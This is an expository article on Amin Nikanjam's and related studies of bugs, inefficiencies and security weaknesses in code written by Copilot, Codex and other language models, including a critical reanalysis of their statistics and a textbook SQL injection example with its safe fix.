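# Amin Nikanjam on bugs and security weaknesses in LLM-generated code

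## Background, and the first study: Copilot compared with students

Amin Nikanjam is a software engineering researcher who has co-authored several studies of code written by large language models (LLMs). An LLM is trained on large amounts of text, here including source code, and continues or answers the text a user gives it. Nikanjam writes in *About me* that he is a researcher at Huawei Canada. He was previously a research associate at Polytechnique Montréal and, before that, an assistant professor at K. N. Toosi University of Technology. Before he published on LLM-generated code, he studied faults in deep learning programs, the software that people write to build and train neural networks. His *Publications* page lists papers on these faults from 2021 onwards.

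Six of his papers bear on the quality of LLM-written code and tests. He is a co-author of each and first author of none.

- Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, compared programs from GitHub's coding assistant with students' programs. The *Journal of Systems and Software* published the paper in 2023. Its subtitle is "Asset or Liability?"
- Tambon and colleagues classified 333 buggy programs in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (preprint 2024, journal 2025).
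- A second paper led by Moradi Dakhel, *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (2024), deals with tests that models write.
- *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025), led by Abbassi, sorts the ways in which generated code falls short, including code that works but is slow or hard to maintain.
- *TaskEval* (2025), led by Tambon, assesses how difficult programming tasks are for LLMs.
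- Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, built a framework for checking whether a new model writes worse code than the one it would replace.

In a closely related paper, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) measured how often Copilot suggested insecure code. Nikanjam is not one of its six authors, though three of them (Majdinasab, Moradi Dakhel and Foutse Khomh) also worked with him on the comparison with students. Polytechnique Montréal's list of his publications does not include the paper.

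### How a model writes code, and how people check it

The text a user gives to a model is a *prompt*. A prompt for code usually contains a function's name and inputs, with a sentence or two on what the function should do. The model handles text in short pieces called tokens. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. The choice normally involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different programs.

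*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public GitHub repositories. With one try per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems, while GPT-3, which had no such extra training, solved none. With 100 tries per problem, Codex produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them.

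Those percentages are pass@k scores. Suppose a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them work. The chance that a random draw of k programs includes at least one that works is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Pass@k is the average of that chance over all the problems. It treats a problem as solved if any of the k programs works, whereas the Copilot study mostly counts the share of all suggestions that work.

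GitHub launched Copilot, which is built on Codex, in June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). Copilot works in a programmer's editor and suggests lines or whole functions as the programmer types.

In these figures, code counts as "working" if it passes its unit tests. A unit test, as Abbassi and colleagues explain it, runs the code on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected result. If a function should return the largest number in a list, one test might supply 3, 7 and 2 and expect 7. Passing that test shows that the function gives the right answer for that input, but not that it handles an empty list or a list of negative numbers, which need their own tests.

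A bug is a fault that makes a program do something other than what the user asked. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. The two overlap. Bojanova, in *BF Software Security Concepts*, describes a vulnerability as a chain that starts with a defect in the code or its specification and ends in an error open to attack. For example, a missing check on input leads to a number too large for its storage, which leads to data being written to the wrong part of memory, which may let an outsider run commands on the machine. The program still works for someone who supplies only sensible input, which is why ordinary unit tests can pass on unsafe code, and why the studies of bugs and the study of security need different methods.

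### Textbook algorithms, thirty days apart

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues began with 21 problems from a standard textbook, *Introduction to Algorithms*. Eight were methods of sorting a list, four were tasks on binary search trees, five were on graphs, and four were on choosing activities that do not overlap in time. They rewrote the descriptions in their own words to reduce the chance that Copilot would repeat a memorised answer. They sent each prompt three times, collecting up to ten suggestions each time, and repeated the whole trial 30 days later.

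A suggestion counted as correct only if it passed unit tests and used the algorithm that the prompt described. Two of the authors checked the algorithm by hand, because a program that simply calls Python's built-in sorting function will pass any test of sorting without containing a bubble sort. The *correct ratio* is the share of suggestions that met both conditions. The authors were lenient with some graph programs that failed whenever a node's name was not a whole number, labelling them correct because they worked in normal use.

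Copilot produced at least one correct solution for 18 of the 21 problems in the first trial and for 11 in the second, a month later. The share of its solutions that were correct fell from 100% to zero for bubble sort and from 75% to zero for depth-first search, a way of exploring a graph. It rose from zero to 9% for heap sort and stayed at 100% for insertion sort and breadth-first search. The paper's averages for sorting, 51% and then 35%, understate the fall because they leave out the problems for which Copilot found no correct solution. Over all eight sorting problems, the averages are 45% and 17%.

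It is unclear why the results changed so much. The authors had no access to the model, and they mention both the inconsistency natural to LLMs and possible updates to Copilot. The bubble sorts went from all correct to none correct, which looks more like a changed model than chance. But chance is harder to rule out because suggestions for the same prompt tend to resemble each other and so are not independent.

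The authors also asked whether Copilot could repeat itself. They called a correct solution *reproducible* within a trial if it turned up in all three attempts, and across trials if a solution from the first trial turned up again in the second. To apply that rule they needed a definition of "the same solution", and comparing text would not do. Here are three programs in outline, all of which Copilot offered in a single list of ten for the task of removing duplicates from a list:

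- one loops over the list with a variable called `item` and keeps each value it has not yet seen
- one does the same with a variable called `i`
- one is the first program again with a comment added.

Copilot was supposed to filter out duplicates, but its filter apparently compared characters, so it let all three through.

The researchers instead compared abstract syntax trees. A syntax tree represents the structure of a program, with the function at the top, its loops and conditions as branches, and names and values at the tips. The method builds a tree for each program, removes the tips that hold variable and function names, ignores comments, and scores the similarity of the remaining trees from 0 to 1. The three programs above score 1 against each other, so two of them are discarded as duplicates. Majdinasab and colleagues later used the same method in their security study. They pointed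 out that the earlier work they were replicating had compared sequences of tokens, and so had kept programs that differed only in names or comments.

The score measures form, though, so programs that behave identically can score below 1. Two of Copilot's insertion sorts differed only in that one stored the length of the list before using it and the other wrote a comparison the opposite way round, yet they scored slightly under 1. This pair contradicts the paper's claim elsewhere that any score below 1 means a difference in functionality. The reproducibility results are therefore somewhat strict. In the first trial, Copilot exactly repeated a correct solution for 7 of the 18 problems it had solved.

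### Five course assignments

The authors compared Copilot with students using a dataset that Hu, Ahmed and colleagues published in *Refactory*. It contains 2,442 correct and 1,783 buggy attempts by 361 undergraduates at the National University of Singapore at five assignments from an introductory Python course. The authors gave Copilot each assignment five times and collected ten suggestions each time, for a total of 50 solutions per assignment. They calculated the students' correct ratio from all of the students' attempts. To compare repair effort, they sampled the student programs down to the same number as Copilot's, repeated the sampling five times and averaged the results.

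The tool that did the repairs is also called Refactory. It rewrites known correct programs into equivalent forms and finds the one whose structure is closest to the buggy program. It then runs the correct version to work out what each block of code should do, and searches for changes that make the buggy blocks do the same. The *repair rate* is the share of buggy programs that pass all the tests afterwards. *Relative patch size* is the number of edits needed to turn the buggy syntax tree into the repaired one, divided by the size of the buggy tree. A value of 0.33 means roughly one edit for every three elements of the buggy tree.

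| Assignment | Copilot correct, first suggestion only | Copilot correct, all 50 | Students correct | Repair rate, Copilot / students | Relative patch size, Copilot / students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number's place in a sorted list | 60% | 36% | 57% | 94% / 98% | 0.48 / 0.40 |
| Identify unique birthdays | 0% | 0% | 40% | 92% / 82% | 0.28 / 0.44 |
| Remove duplicates | 100% | 56% | 64% | 91% / 96% | 0.26 / 0.30 |
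| Sort people by age, oldest first | 0% | 14% | 54% | 100% / 85% | 0.15 / 0.29 |
| Return the k largest numbers | 100% | 76% | 79% | 100% / 85% | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| Average as published | 52% | 35% | 59% | 95% / 89% | 0.33 / 0.35 |

Students were correct more often than Copilot on every assignment when all 50 of its suggestions are counted. Copilot's first suggestions were better, and on three of the five assignments 13 of 15 were correct, a higher rate than the students'. Five tries per assignment is a very small sample, however. Most of the overall gap comes from the other two assignments, birthdays and ages, where Copilot's errors had little to do with algorithms.

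The description of the age assignment specified a list with "older people" at the front. In 92% of its suggestions, Copilot sorted the list in the default order, youngest first. When the researchers replaced the phrase with "descending order", the correct ratio rose from 14% to 79%.

The birthday assignment called for three separate functions, but Copilot tried to do everything in one, so every solution failed. When the researchers split the description into three, the success rate rose to 88% for one function and 40% for another. The third stayed at zero because Copilot read the second item in each date as the month, while the tests put the month first. Adding one sample input raised that function to 91%. The researchers spot-checked student programs and found none with this mistake. They suspected that the lecturer had explained the format in class. If so, the students had information that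 Copilot did not, and part of the gap on this assignment is due to the prompt.

The result for the k largest numbers errs in the opposite direction. The assignment banned Python's functions `sort` and `sorted`. Most students complied, but all of Copilot's correct solutions used them, so enforcing the ban would reduce its score from 76% to zero. The unit tests checked only the output and could not detect the violations. The authors had checked by hand for this kind of shortcut in the textbook problems, but here they relied on the tests alone.

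The students' 59% also needs careful reading because it is the share of attempts that were correct, and does not show how many students eventually solved each problem. The collection holds 4,225 attempts by 361 people at five assignments, so many students must have attempted the same assignment more than once.

Copilot's bugs were easier to repair on average. The repair tool fixed 95% of them, against 89% of the students', and took 4.9 seconds per program against 6.5. Some of Copilot's buggy programs needed only a change from "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". Patches were smallest in the age assignment, which makes sense if the usual fault was a list in reverse order. In the sorted-list assignment, however, Copilot's bugs took 9.6 seconds to repair, against 2.6 for the students', and needed larger patches. The overall difference in patch size, 0.33 against 0.35, is too small to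 be strong evidence that Copilot's bugs needed smaller patches.

It also matters who repairs the code. Refactory starts with a test suite and at least one correct program. A programmer who asks Copilot for help usually has no correct program and must first notice that something is wrong. The study does not measure the effort this takes.

Asking Copilot again was of limited use too. On the duplicate-removal task, it gave 28 correct solutions over five attempts, but only 2 were distinct when compared by syntax tree. A sample of the students' work contained 22 correct solutions, 21 of them distinct. Copilot's correct programs were generally simpler, averaging 2.8 on a measure that counts the independent paths through the code, against 3.9 for the students. Simpler code is easier to read and change, but some of the difference arose because Copilot used sorting functions despite the ban on them.

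These figures all come from an early Copilot that completed one function at a time. GitHub now offers developers a Copilot toolkit that can plan, use other tools, edit files and run commands. By late 2026, coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But newer models have not improved in every respect. Abbassi and colleagues found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse at handling missing imports than the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

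### An asset to experts and a liability to novices?

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues concluded that Copilot can be an asset for expert developers but can become a liability for novices. They reasoned that Copilot's suggestions are comparable in quality to those of junior programmers, but that some are buggy or inefficient. An expert will recognise the bad ones and discard or fix them, whereas a novice may accept them.

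The comparison with students supports the first two steps, within the limits above, but nothing in the study tests the third. The authors compared finished programs and did not watch anyone, expert or novice, use Copilot. They acknowledge that their measures cannot show how people interact with the tool. The third step is plausible, but most programmers would probably have guessed it before reading the paper, and the data do not make it much more likely.

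The rewording trials come closest to showing that expertise helps people use Copilot. "Descending order" is a programmer's phrase, and someone who knows to use it will get a working program far more often than someone who writes about older people at the front. This suggests that expertise may help in writing the prompt, apart from any help in spotting bugs afterwards. However, the researchers who did the rewording had already seen how Copilot failed, so it is unclear whether an ordinary expert would choose the better wording the first time.

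The division into experts and novices also does not fit every case. A student whose course supplies good unit tests can reject a wrong answer without understanding it, while an experienced developer working in a hurry without tests may well accept one. If safe use depends on checking the code, access to tests could matter as much as skill, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Nikanjam and his co-authors also suggest that novices might improve their programming by working with Copilot's suggestions, a benefit to weigh against the risk.

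The choice of tasks weakens the "asset" half of the conclusion in particular. The researchers deliberately picked problems that Copilot could answer, because they wanted programs to analyse. That is reasonable for studying the quality of answers, but it cannot show how often an expert would get a useful answer at work. The researchers assume that their findings carry over to professional programming because larger programs are built from basic algorithms and data structures. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, since Copilot had trouble combining several functions and following longer descriptions, and professional work involves a great deal of both.

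One early experiment, described by Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, did observe users. Vaithilingam and colleagues gave 24 participants three Python tasks and found that Copilot did not necessarily make them faster or more successful. The participants still preferred to have Copilot because it gave them a good starting point. To test the claim about expertise, researchers would have to give experienced and inexperienced programmers the same tasks and count how many of Copilot's wrong suggestions each group accepted.

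## Ten kinds of bug in code written by language models

In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) read 333 failing programs and grouped their bugs into ten recurring patterns. The comparison with students had only counted Copilot's failures. Nikanjam is the third of the paper's six authors.

The programs came from CoderEval, a benchmark that uses functions from open-source projects on GitHub. Its Python part has 230 functions, each with a docstring (a short description at the top of the function), a reference solution and unit tests. Earlier studies of LLM bugs had relied heavily on programming-contest puzzles, and the authors wanted tasks closer to everyday work.

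CoderEval already included ten attempts at each function by each of three models, Codex and the weaker CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. The prompt was the function's first line and its docstring. The benchmark software replaces the original function with each attempt and runs the unit tests. Nikanjam and his coauthors left out functions that rely on other code in the same project, because even a good programmer would struggle to write those from the docstring alone. That left 1,997 failing programs, from which they sampled 333, about equally from each model.

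Tambon and Moradi Dakhel labelled the programs separately, and Nikanjam broke ties. They started without a list of categories, so each made up labels, which the team then merged. The first 33 programs produced eight categories and the next 100 produced two more. The last 200 produced none, which is a good sign that ten are enough for this set of programs. According to the paper, the two labellers agreed on 78.2% of the programs before discussing them, but its round-by-round counts give 77.5%.

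| Pattern | Meaning | Share of labels | Programs out of 333 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The code does something other than the task in the prompt. One program should have converted a number to text using a given alphabet, but returned the single letter at that position. | 20.77% | 102 |
| Missing corner case | The code works except for a few unusual inputs. | 15.27% | 75 |
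| Silly mistake | The code contains something pointless, such as a condition with the same statement in both branches. | 9.57% | 47 |
| Hallucinated object | The code uses a function or other object that does not exist. | 9.57% | 47 |
| Incomplete generation | The function is empty or breaks off partway. | 9.57% | 47 |
| Wrong attribute | The code refers to a property that an object does not have, or to the wrong one. | 8.55% | 42 |
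| Non-prompted consideration | The code includes an unrequested step that causes an error. | 8.15% | 40 |
| Prompt-biased code | The code follows an example or a word in the prompt too closely. One prompt used a four-cornered shape as its example, and the program worked only for four corners. | 6.52% | 32 |
| Syntax error | The code breaks the grammar of Python, for instance by leaving a bracket open. | 6.11% | 30 |
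| Wrong input type | The code gives a real function the wrong kind of value. | 5.91% | 29 |

The percentages add up to 100 even though 38% of the programs have more than one label, so they are shares of labels, not programs. They are consistent with a total of 491 labels. Misinterpretation accounts for about 102 of those, or roughly 31% of the 333 programs. The paper describes 20.77% as the proportion of buggy programs with that fault, although it is a share of labels.

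The authors sampled only programs that had failed, so the study gives no rate of bugs. It shows how often misunderstanding the task is among the faults in Codex's failed programs, but not how often it happens across all the programs Codex writes. Smaller differences in the table also deserve little weight, since the labellers initially disagreed on more than one program in five.

### An unrequested sort and a missing host name

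Two programs by Codex show how the labels work, and how much depends on the labeller and the reference solution.

The first involves `argparse`, a Python library that handles the options a user types after a command, such as `--verbose`. The prompt described a function that takes an `argparse` parser and returns its flags in one string, separated by spaces. Codex's function sorts the flags before joining them, with `" ".join(sorted(flags))`. The prompt did not mention sorting, so the flags can come out in the wrong order. The authors open their paper with this example. They labelled it a non-prompted consideration, and they call such an addition "something that a human developer would rarely do".

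The function has at least two other problems, which the paper does not mention. It keeps only the first name of each option, so if a user can type either `-h` or `--help`, it drops one of them. Also, when a command has subcommands, the function calls itself, gets back a string and adds it to its list, which in Python adds every character as a separate item. The sort is a real example of an unrequested step, but deleting `sorted` would not be enough to repair the program.

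The second function should return true if a host name or address refers to the computer running the program. The docstring contains little more than that. Codex's version accepts `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1`, which are standard ways for a computer to refer to itself. The reference solution also accepts the machine's own network name, which it looks up in three ways. The authors labelled Codex's version a missing corner case.

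It is debatable whether this is a bug in the ordinary sense. The docstring never mentioned the machine's name, although the prompt imported Python's `socket` library, which can look up that name, and a careful programmer might have inferred that it was needed. The reference solution leaves out `::1`, the equivalent of `127.0.0.1` in the newer IPv6 address system. Each program covers a case that the other misses, and Codex's counts as buggy because the other is the reference.

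Missing corner cases made up 10.41% of the bugs in functions that needed no library, 17.84% in those that used Python's standard library and 22.35% in those that used other public libraries. Tambon and colleagues suggest that prompts for the library tasks often lacked information on how to use the library. That would fit the host-name example, where the missing cases all depended on library calls.

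### Codex and the weaker models

Missing corner cases were the most common pattern in Codex's failures, at 23.53% of its labels, followed by misinterpretation at 15.03%. Misinterpretation was the most common pattern for the other two models, at 22.84% for CodeGen and 24.11% for PanGu-Coder. CodeGen had the largest shares of silly mistakes, incomplete functions and syntax errors, and PanGu-Coder had the largest share of hallucinated objects. When a model could not solve a task, it sometimes called a function that did not exist, with a name made from words in the prompt, as if that function would do the work.

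Missed corner cases make up a larger share of Codex's failures than of CodeGen's, partly because Codex is the stronger model. A program can miss a corner case only if it handles the ordinary cases, and many of CodeGen's failed programs did not. The higher share therefore does not mean that Codex overlooks more corner cases. Codex may even overlook fewer per program written, but the study cannot show this because it left out the programs that passed.

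Codex also had the largest share of non-prompted considerations, at 11.76%, compared with 6.60% for CodeGen and 6.38% for PanGu-Coder. One programmer surveyed for the paper similarly found Copilot more likely than browser-based chatbots to suggest redundant or unnecessary code.

### What 34 users reported

To check whether the patterns were specific to CoderEval, the authors emailed a questionnaire to 382 people who had contributed to GitHub projects containing LLM-generated code or published research on the subject. They also posted it on two Reddit forums. They received 34 replies, 25 of them from people in universities, including 12 PhD students. Nearly all the respondents used ChatGPT.

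Eighty per cent of respondents said they often or always met bugs when they generated code with an LLM, and every respondent had met at least one. They rated each bug pattern from 1 to 5. Missing corner cases scored 3.23 for frequency and were the only pattern to score above 3 for difficulty of diagnosis. That difficulty makes sense, since the code runs normally until someone supplies the unusual input. Misinterpretation was the hardest to fix, because the code is often so far from the task that the user has to prompt again or rewrite it. Syntax errors and silly mistakes were rare and easy to deal with.

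The survey gives reasonable support for the claim that users meet all ten patterns, but much less for the claim that they meet them in proportions similar to those in the sample. The rank correlation between respondents' frequency scores and each pattern's share of a model's bugs was 0.47 for Codex, 0.28 for PanGu-Coder and −0.18 for CodeGen. With only ten patterns, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even the figure for Codex could well be chance. Tambon and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that their sample is representative.

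### Do people make the same mistakes?

Tambon and colleagues conclude that bugs in LLM-generated code differ from those in human code, pointing to identical branches, calls to undefined functions and references to properties that do not exist. Survey respondents mostly rated such errors as too trivial for a competent developer to make, but rated misinterpretation and missing corner cases as more like human mistakes. The difference matters because many tools for testing and repairing software rely on knowledge of the mistakes that people make.

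Tambon and colleagues had no human programs to compare with, and contrasted unedited model output with their own and their respondents' general impressions of developers' code. People also mistype names and call functions they have not yet written, but their editing software marks these errors and they correct them before anyone else sees the code. Tambon and colleagues note that such software catches some of the patterns they found. The difference they describe may therefore partly reflect which mistakes people correct before they finish, rather than which they make. A fairer test would compare the models' output with people's first drafts, or run the same automatic checks on both before counting the bugs.

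Fan, Gao and colleagues (2022) had concluded the opposite in *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, that Codex makes similar mistakes to human contestants. They gave Codex 113 easy and medium LeetCode contest tasks, all newer than its training data, and it solved 46. They repaired 335 wrong solutions to the other tasks by hand, changing as little as possible, and classified each by the repair it needed, using categories from Codeflaws, a collection of incorrect contest entries by people. About 57% of the solutions used the wrong algorithm and 11% had syntax errors. Fan and colleagues based their conclusion on the rest, many of which needed the same sorts of change as the human entries, such as a different operator or variable.

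This is not strong evidence of similarity either. Researchers who start with categories for human bugs will tend to find human-looking bugs, and a category such as "replace a variable" describes the repair without explaining the mistake. Overlapping categories also do not show that people and Codex make each kind of mistake equally often.

Tambon and colleagues say that their results do not confirm Fan's conclusion, and they attribute the difference to CoderEval's tasks, which come from real projects and have shorter descriptions. That may explain part of the difference, but Fan and colleagues also found calls to undefined functions in Codex's contest solutions, which they classified as syntax errors, and they separately listed irrelevant helper functions as a recurring symptom. The two teams seem to have found some of the same problems and classified them differently. The evidence supports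 the narrower claim that unedited LLM code contains errors that seldom survive in finished human code.

Some of the prompts were also faulty. In one task, the docstring described turning text into bytes, while the reference solution turned bytes into text, and a stray line break made the sentence harder to follow. Up to 72% of the bug labels for that task were "missing corner case". In another task, the docstring did not match what the tests checked, and every failure in the sample was labelled a misinterpretation. A human programmer with only those prompts might also have failed.

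The authors have two answers to this. They note that all three models solved the second of these tasks at least once from the same prompt, so it was possible. They also argue that missing information could explain misinterpretation and missing corner cases but not the other patterns, which they put at 64% of the sample. This second argument is convincing for some patterns. For example, one program tried to find the minimum of a list of Python classes, which would make no sense under any docstring. However, the 64% is again a share of labels, and it includes prompt-biased code, which the authors elsewhere connect with ambiguous prompts. Without that pattern, the figure would be 57%.

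All these percentages come from the 2024 preprint, which used only docstrings as prompts. The 2025 journal version adds results for prompts written by developers who had seen the reference solution but not the docstring. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reports that these prompts led to fewer syntax errors and silly mistakes, but missing corner cases were still the most common bug for Codex, and misinterpretation was still the most common for the other two models. Poor docstrings are therefore unlikely to be the main reason these two patterns are so common.

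### Rarer, but still there?

Tambon and colleagues predicted that better models would make these bugs less common but that the patterns were "likely to persist". They reasoned that several of the patterns, including hallucinated objects and prompt-biased code, arise from the way LLMs generate text.

Gao and colleagues, including Khomh, who co-wrote the 333-bug study, reached a broadly similar conclusion in a survey of 72 studies. They compared results for successive GPT models up to GPT-4o and found that low-level bugs seemed to decline while errors of logic and meaning became more prominent. But the comparison counts which kinds of bug researchers reported, not how many programs contained them, and researchers had studied some models far more than others, with little work on GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues therefore advise caution, and the trend is better treated as a plausible hypothesis than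 as a measurement.

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) analysed a much larger sample of 86,726 programs that either would not compile or crashed when run. (Compiling translates code into a form the computer can run, and it fails if the code breaks the language's rules.) Seven models had written the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust as solutions to 1,651 contest-style problems. An LLM classified the errors, and its labels exactly matched human labels in 81% to 91% of test cases, depending on the language and the kind of error.

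One comparison fits the prediction closely. The general model Qwen2.5 (14B) produced 2,486 compilation errors in C++, while a version of the same size with extra training on code produced 970, but the mix of errors hardly changed. Missing imports, where a program uses a library without loading it, made up 54% of the first model's errors and 56% of the second's. Calls to undeclared functions, the nearest equivalent to a hallucinated object, made up 8% for both.

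GPT-oss-120b, a newer and larger model from OpenAI, fits the prediction less well. It produced only 102 C++ compilation errors, including one missing import and three calls to undeclared functions, compared with 199 such calls from Qwen2.5. So a pattern can nearly disappear, and the prediction looks too pessimistic about hallucinated functions, at least for short programs in a common language.

Errors at the edges of the data were more persistent. In Java, the most common crash came from reading outside the bounds of a list or array. One program tried to read the element two places back in an array when it was only one place from the start. This resembles a missing corner case, since the code works for most positions. Such errors fell from 460 for Qwen2.5 to 55 for GPT-oss-120b, but they still made up 42% of the newer model's crashes, compared with 50% of the older one's.

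Nogueira and colleagues also gave most of the models their error messages and let them try again. The models removed 86% of the calls to undeclared functions, but only 8% of those programs then passed all their tests. A coding agent that runs its own code would probably remove many hallucinated objects and wrong attributes in the same way before a user sees the code. Misinterpretations and missing corner cases often produce no error message, so they are more likely to reach the user.

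The study cannot confirm that last point, because it excluded programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. It therefore mostly leaves out misinterpretation, the most common of the ten patterns. It also did not test the most advanced models available at the time.

There is some indirect evidence of unrequested changes by newer models. Stoica and Rebedea (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, collected about 3,000 contest submissions and matched the buggy ones with the same programmers' later fixes. They then had three GPT-5-family models repair the buggy versions. The models tended to change more lines than the programmers had, and sometimes replaced the whole program. This suggests that models newer than Codex still do more than a task requires, although a longer repair is not a bug if it works, whereas sorting a list that should have stayed in order is.

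## How often Copilot suggested vulnerable code

In 2023 Vahid Majdinasab, Michael Joshua Bishop, Shawn Rasheed, Arghavan Moradi Dakhel, Amjed Tahir and Foutse Khomh measured how often Copilot suggested insecure Python code. They repeated part of an experiment from 2021, when Copilot was new, to see whether it had become safer. Nikanjam was not a co-author of the 2023 study.

### The 2021 experiment

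*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, tested Copilot on 18 of the 25 types of software weakness that the US organisation MITRE listed as most dangerous in 2021. The types come from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that gives each type a number. CWE-798, for example, is the use of passwords or keys written directly into the code. For each of the 18 types, the researchers wrote three short, unfinished programs, called scenarios, in which a simple completion could easily contain the weakness. They then collected up to 25 completions of each scenario from Copilot.

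They checked most of the results with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for static analysis (checking source code for faults without running it), and inspected the code by hand where CodeQL was unsuitable. CodeQL turns a program into a database, and people write queries that search it for a known pattern, such as text from a web form reaching a database command unchecked. This works on fragments of code that could not run on their own, but it finds only patterns that someone has written a query for, and it can raise false alarms.

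The researchers checked each completion only for the weakness that its scenario targeted, and counted it as vulnerable only if the fault was definite. They did not check whether the code did its task. Of 1,084 completions, 44% were vulnerable (50% in C and 38% in Python). Two smaller experiments brought the total to 1,689 programs, of which about 40% were vulnerable.

In one of the smaller experiments, Pearce and colleagues wrote 17 versions of a single prompt for a database function. With the basic version, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. Adding a securely written database function elsewhere in the file reduced this to 0 of 18, while adding an insecure one raised it to 17 of 18. Other changes had smaller and sometimes unexpected effects. For example, adding a comment that someone had fixed a vulnerability raised the count from 6 to 12.

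### A query that an attacker can rewrite

The weakness in that experiment was SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. In another scenario, a web page receives an order for shares, and Copilot has to write the code that stores it. One of its suggestions in the 2023 study was, in simplified form:

```python
cursor.execute("INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('{}', '{}', '{}')".format(user, stock, quantity))
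```

This line pastes the user's text straight into the command. It works for someone who enters a quantity of 10. But an attacker can enter `1'), ('alice', 'ACME', '1000` instead. The quotation mark after the 1 ends the value early and the rest becomes part of the command, so the database stores a second order, in Alice's name. The safe version passes the command and the values separately:

```python
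cursor.execute("INSERT INTO orders VALUES (%s, %s, %s)", (user, stock, quantity))
```

The database library now treats everything the user typed as a value, so it handles the attacker's text as a quantity and doesn't run it as a command. The two versions are about the same length and do the same thing with ordinary input.

Copilot did produce the safe version in suggestions for other scenarios. One of those suggestions had a different weakness, called unsafe deserialisation. It read data from the user with `yaml.load`, which can let hostile data run commands, instead of `yaml.safe_load`, which accepts only plain values. A suggestion can therefore avoid one weakness and contain another, but both Copilot experiments counted only the weakness being tested for.

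### The same scenarios in 2023

Majdinasab and colleagues kept the 29 Python scenarios, which cover 12 CWEs. By then, GitHub had added a filter to Copilot for common insecure patterns, including hard-coded passwords and SQL injection. Copilot returned an unpredictable number of suggestions, so the researchers asked repeatedly and collected up to 55 per scenario. They discarded suggestions with syntax errors and used syntax trees to remove duplicates. CodeQL checked most of the remaining suggestions. Two of the researchers judged 141 by hand and agreed on 18 of the 20 they both examined.

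They reported that the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% (209 of 572) in the original study to 27.25% (112 of 411) in theirs. These figures match their table of results, but the text of the preprint also gives a fall from 35.35% to 25.06% and totals of 550 and 447 suggestions, which do not. The 25.06% appears to be 112 divided by 447.

The starting figure also needs correcting, to 219 vulnerable suggestions out of 571, or 38.35%. For one scenario on hard-coded passwords, the paper's table gives the original result as 1 vulnerable suggestion out of 22, but Pearce and colleagues reported 11 out of 21. The table below uses the corrected count and adds up the scenarios for each weakness.

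| Weakness | Vulnerable in 2021 | Vulnerable in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly protected credentials (CWE-522) | 40 of 61 (66%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Upload of dangerous files (CWE-434) | 32 of 63 (51%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (CWE-22) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
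| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 23 of 65 (35%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 20 of 57 (35%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Wrong file permissions (CWE-732) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 20 of 68 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 16 of 55 (29%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a user's text as code (CWE-79) | 4 of 39 (10%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
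| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 1 of 43 (2%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| All | 219 of 571 (38%) | 112 of 411 (27%) |

Copilot's first suggestion, which a hurried user is most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 11 of the 29 scenarios in 2021 and 5 in 2023. The change varied widely by type of flaw. Weakly protected credentials almost disappeared, while the rate of unsafe deserialisation doubled.

### Did Copilot become safer?

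The second study also used a newer version of CodeQL, and the original custom queries for hard-coded credentials and for one file-access scenario no longer worked with it. The researchers used other queries for the same weaknesses and found no vulnerable suggestions in any of the four scenarios affected. GitHub's new filter and the new queries may each explain some of that result. Without those scenarios, the overall rate fell from 37.9% (189 of 499) in the original study to 31.3% (112 of 358) in the second. Both rates are calculated from the paper's table and do not appear in the paper.

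The largest improvement is also doubtful. Pearce and colleagues counted credentials as weakly protected if the code stored passwords with an outdated scrambling method, such as MD5. Majdinasab and colleagues write that they ignored the method's strength because they thought it irrelevant. But elsewhere in the paper they define this weakness as the use of a weak method, and report that Copilot's first suggestions used stronger ones. Some of the fall from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46 may therefore be real, but it is impossible to tell how much.

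If the three credential scenarios are left out as well, the improvement disappears. The rate of vulnerable suggestions is 34.0% in the original study (149 of 438) and 34.9% in the replication (109 of 312). The first suggestion is vulnerable in 6 of the remaining 22 scenarios in the original study and in 5 in the replication.

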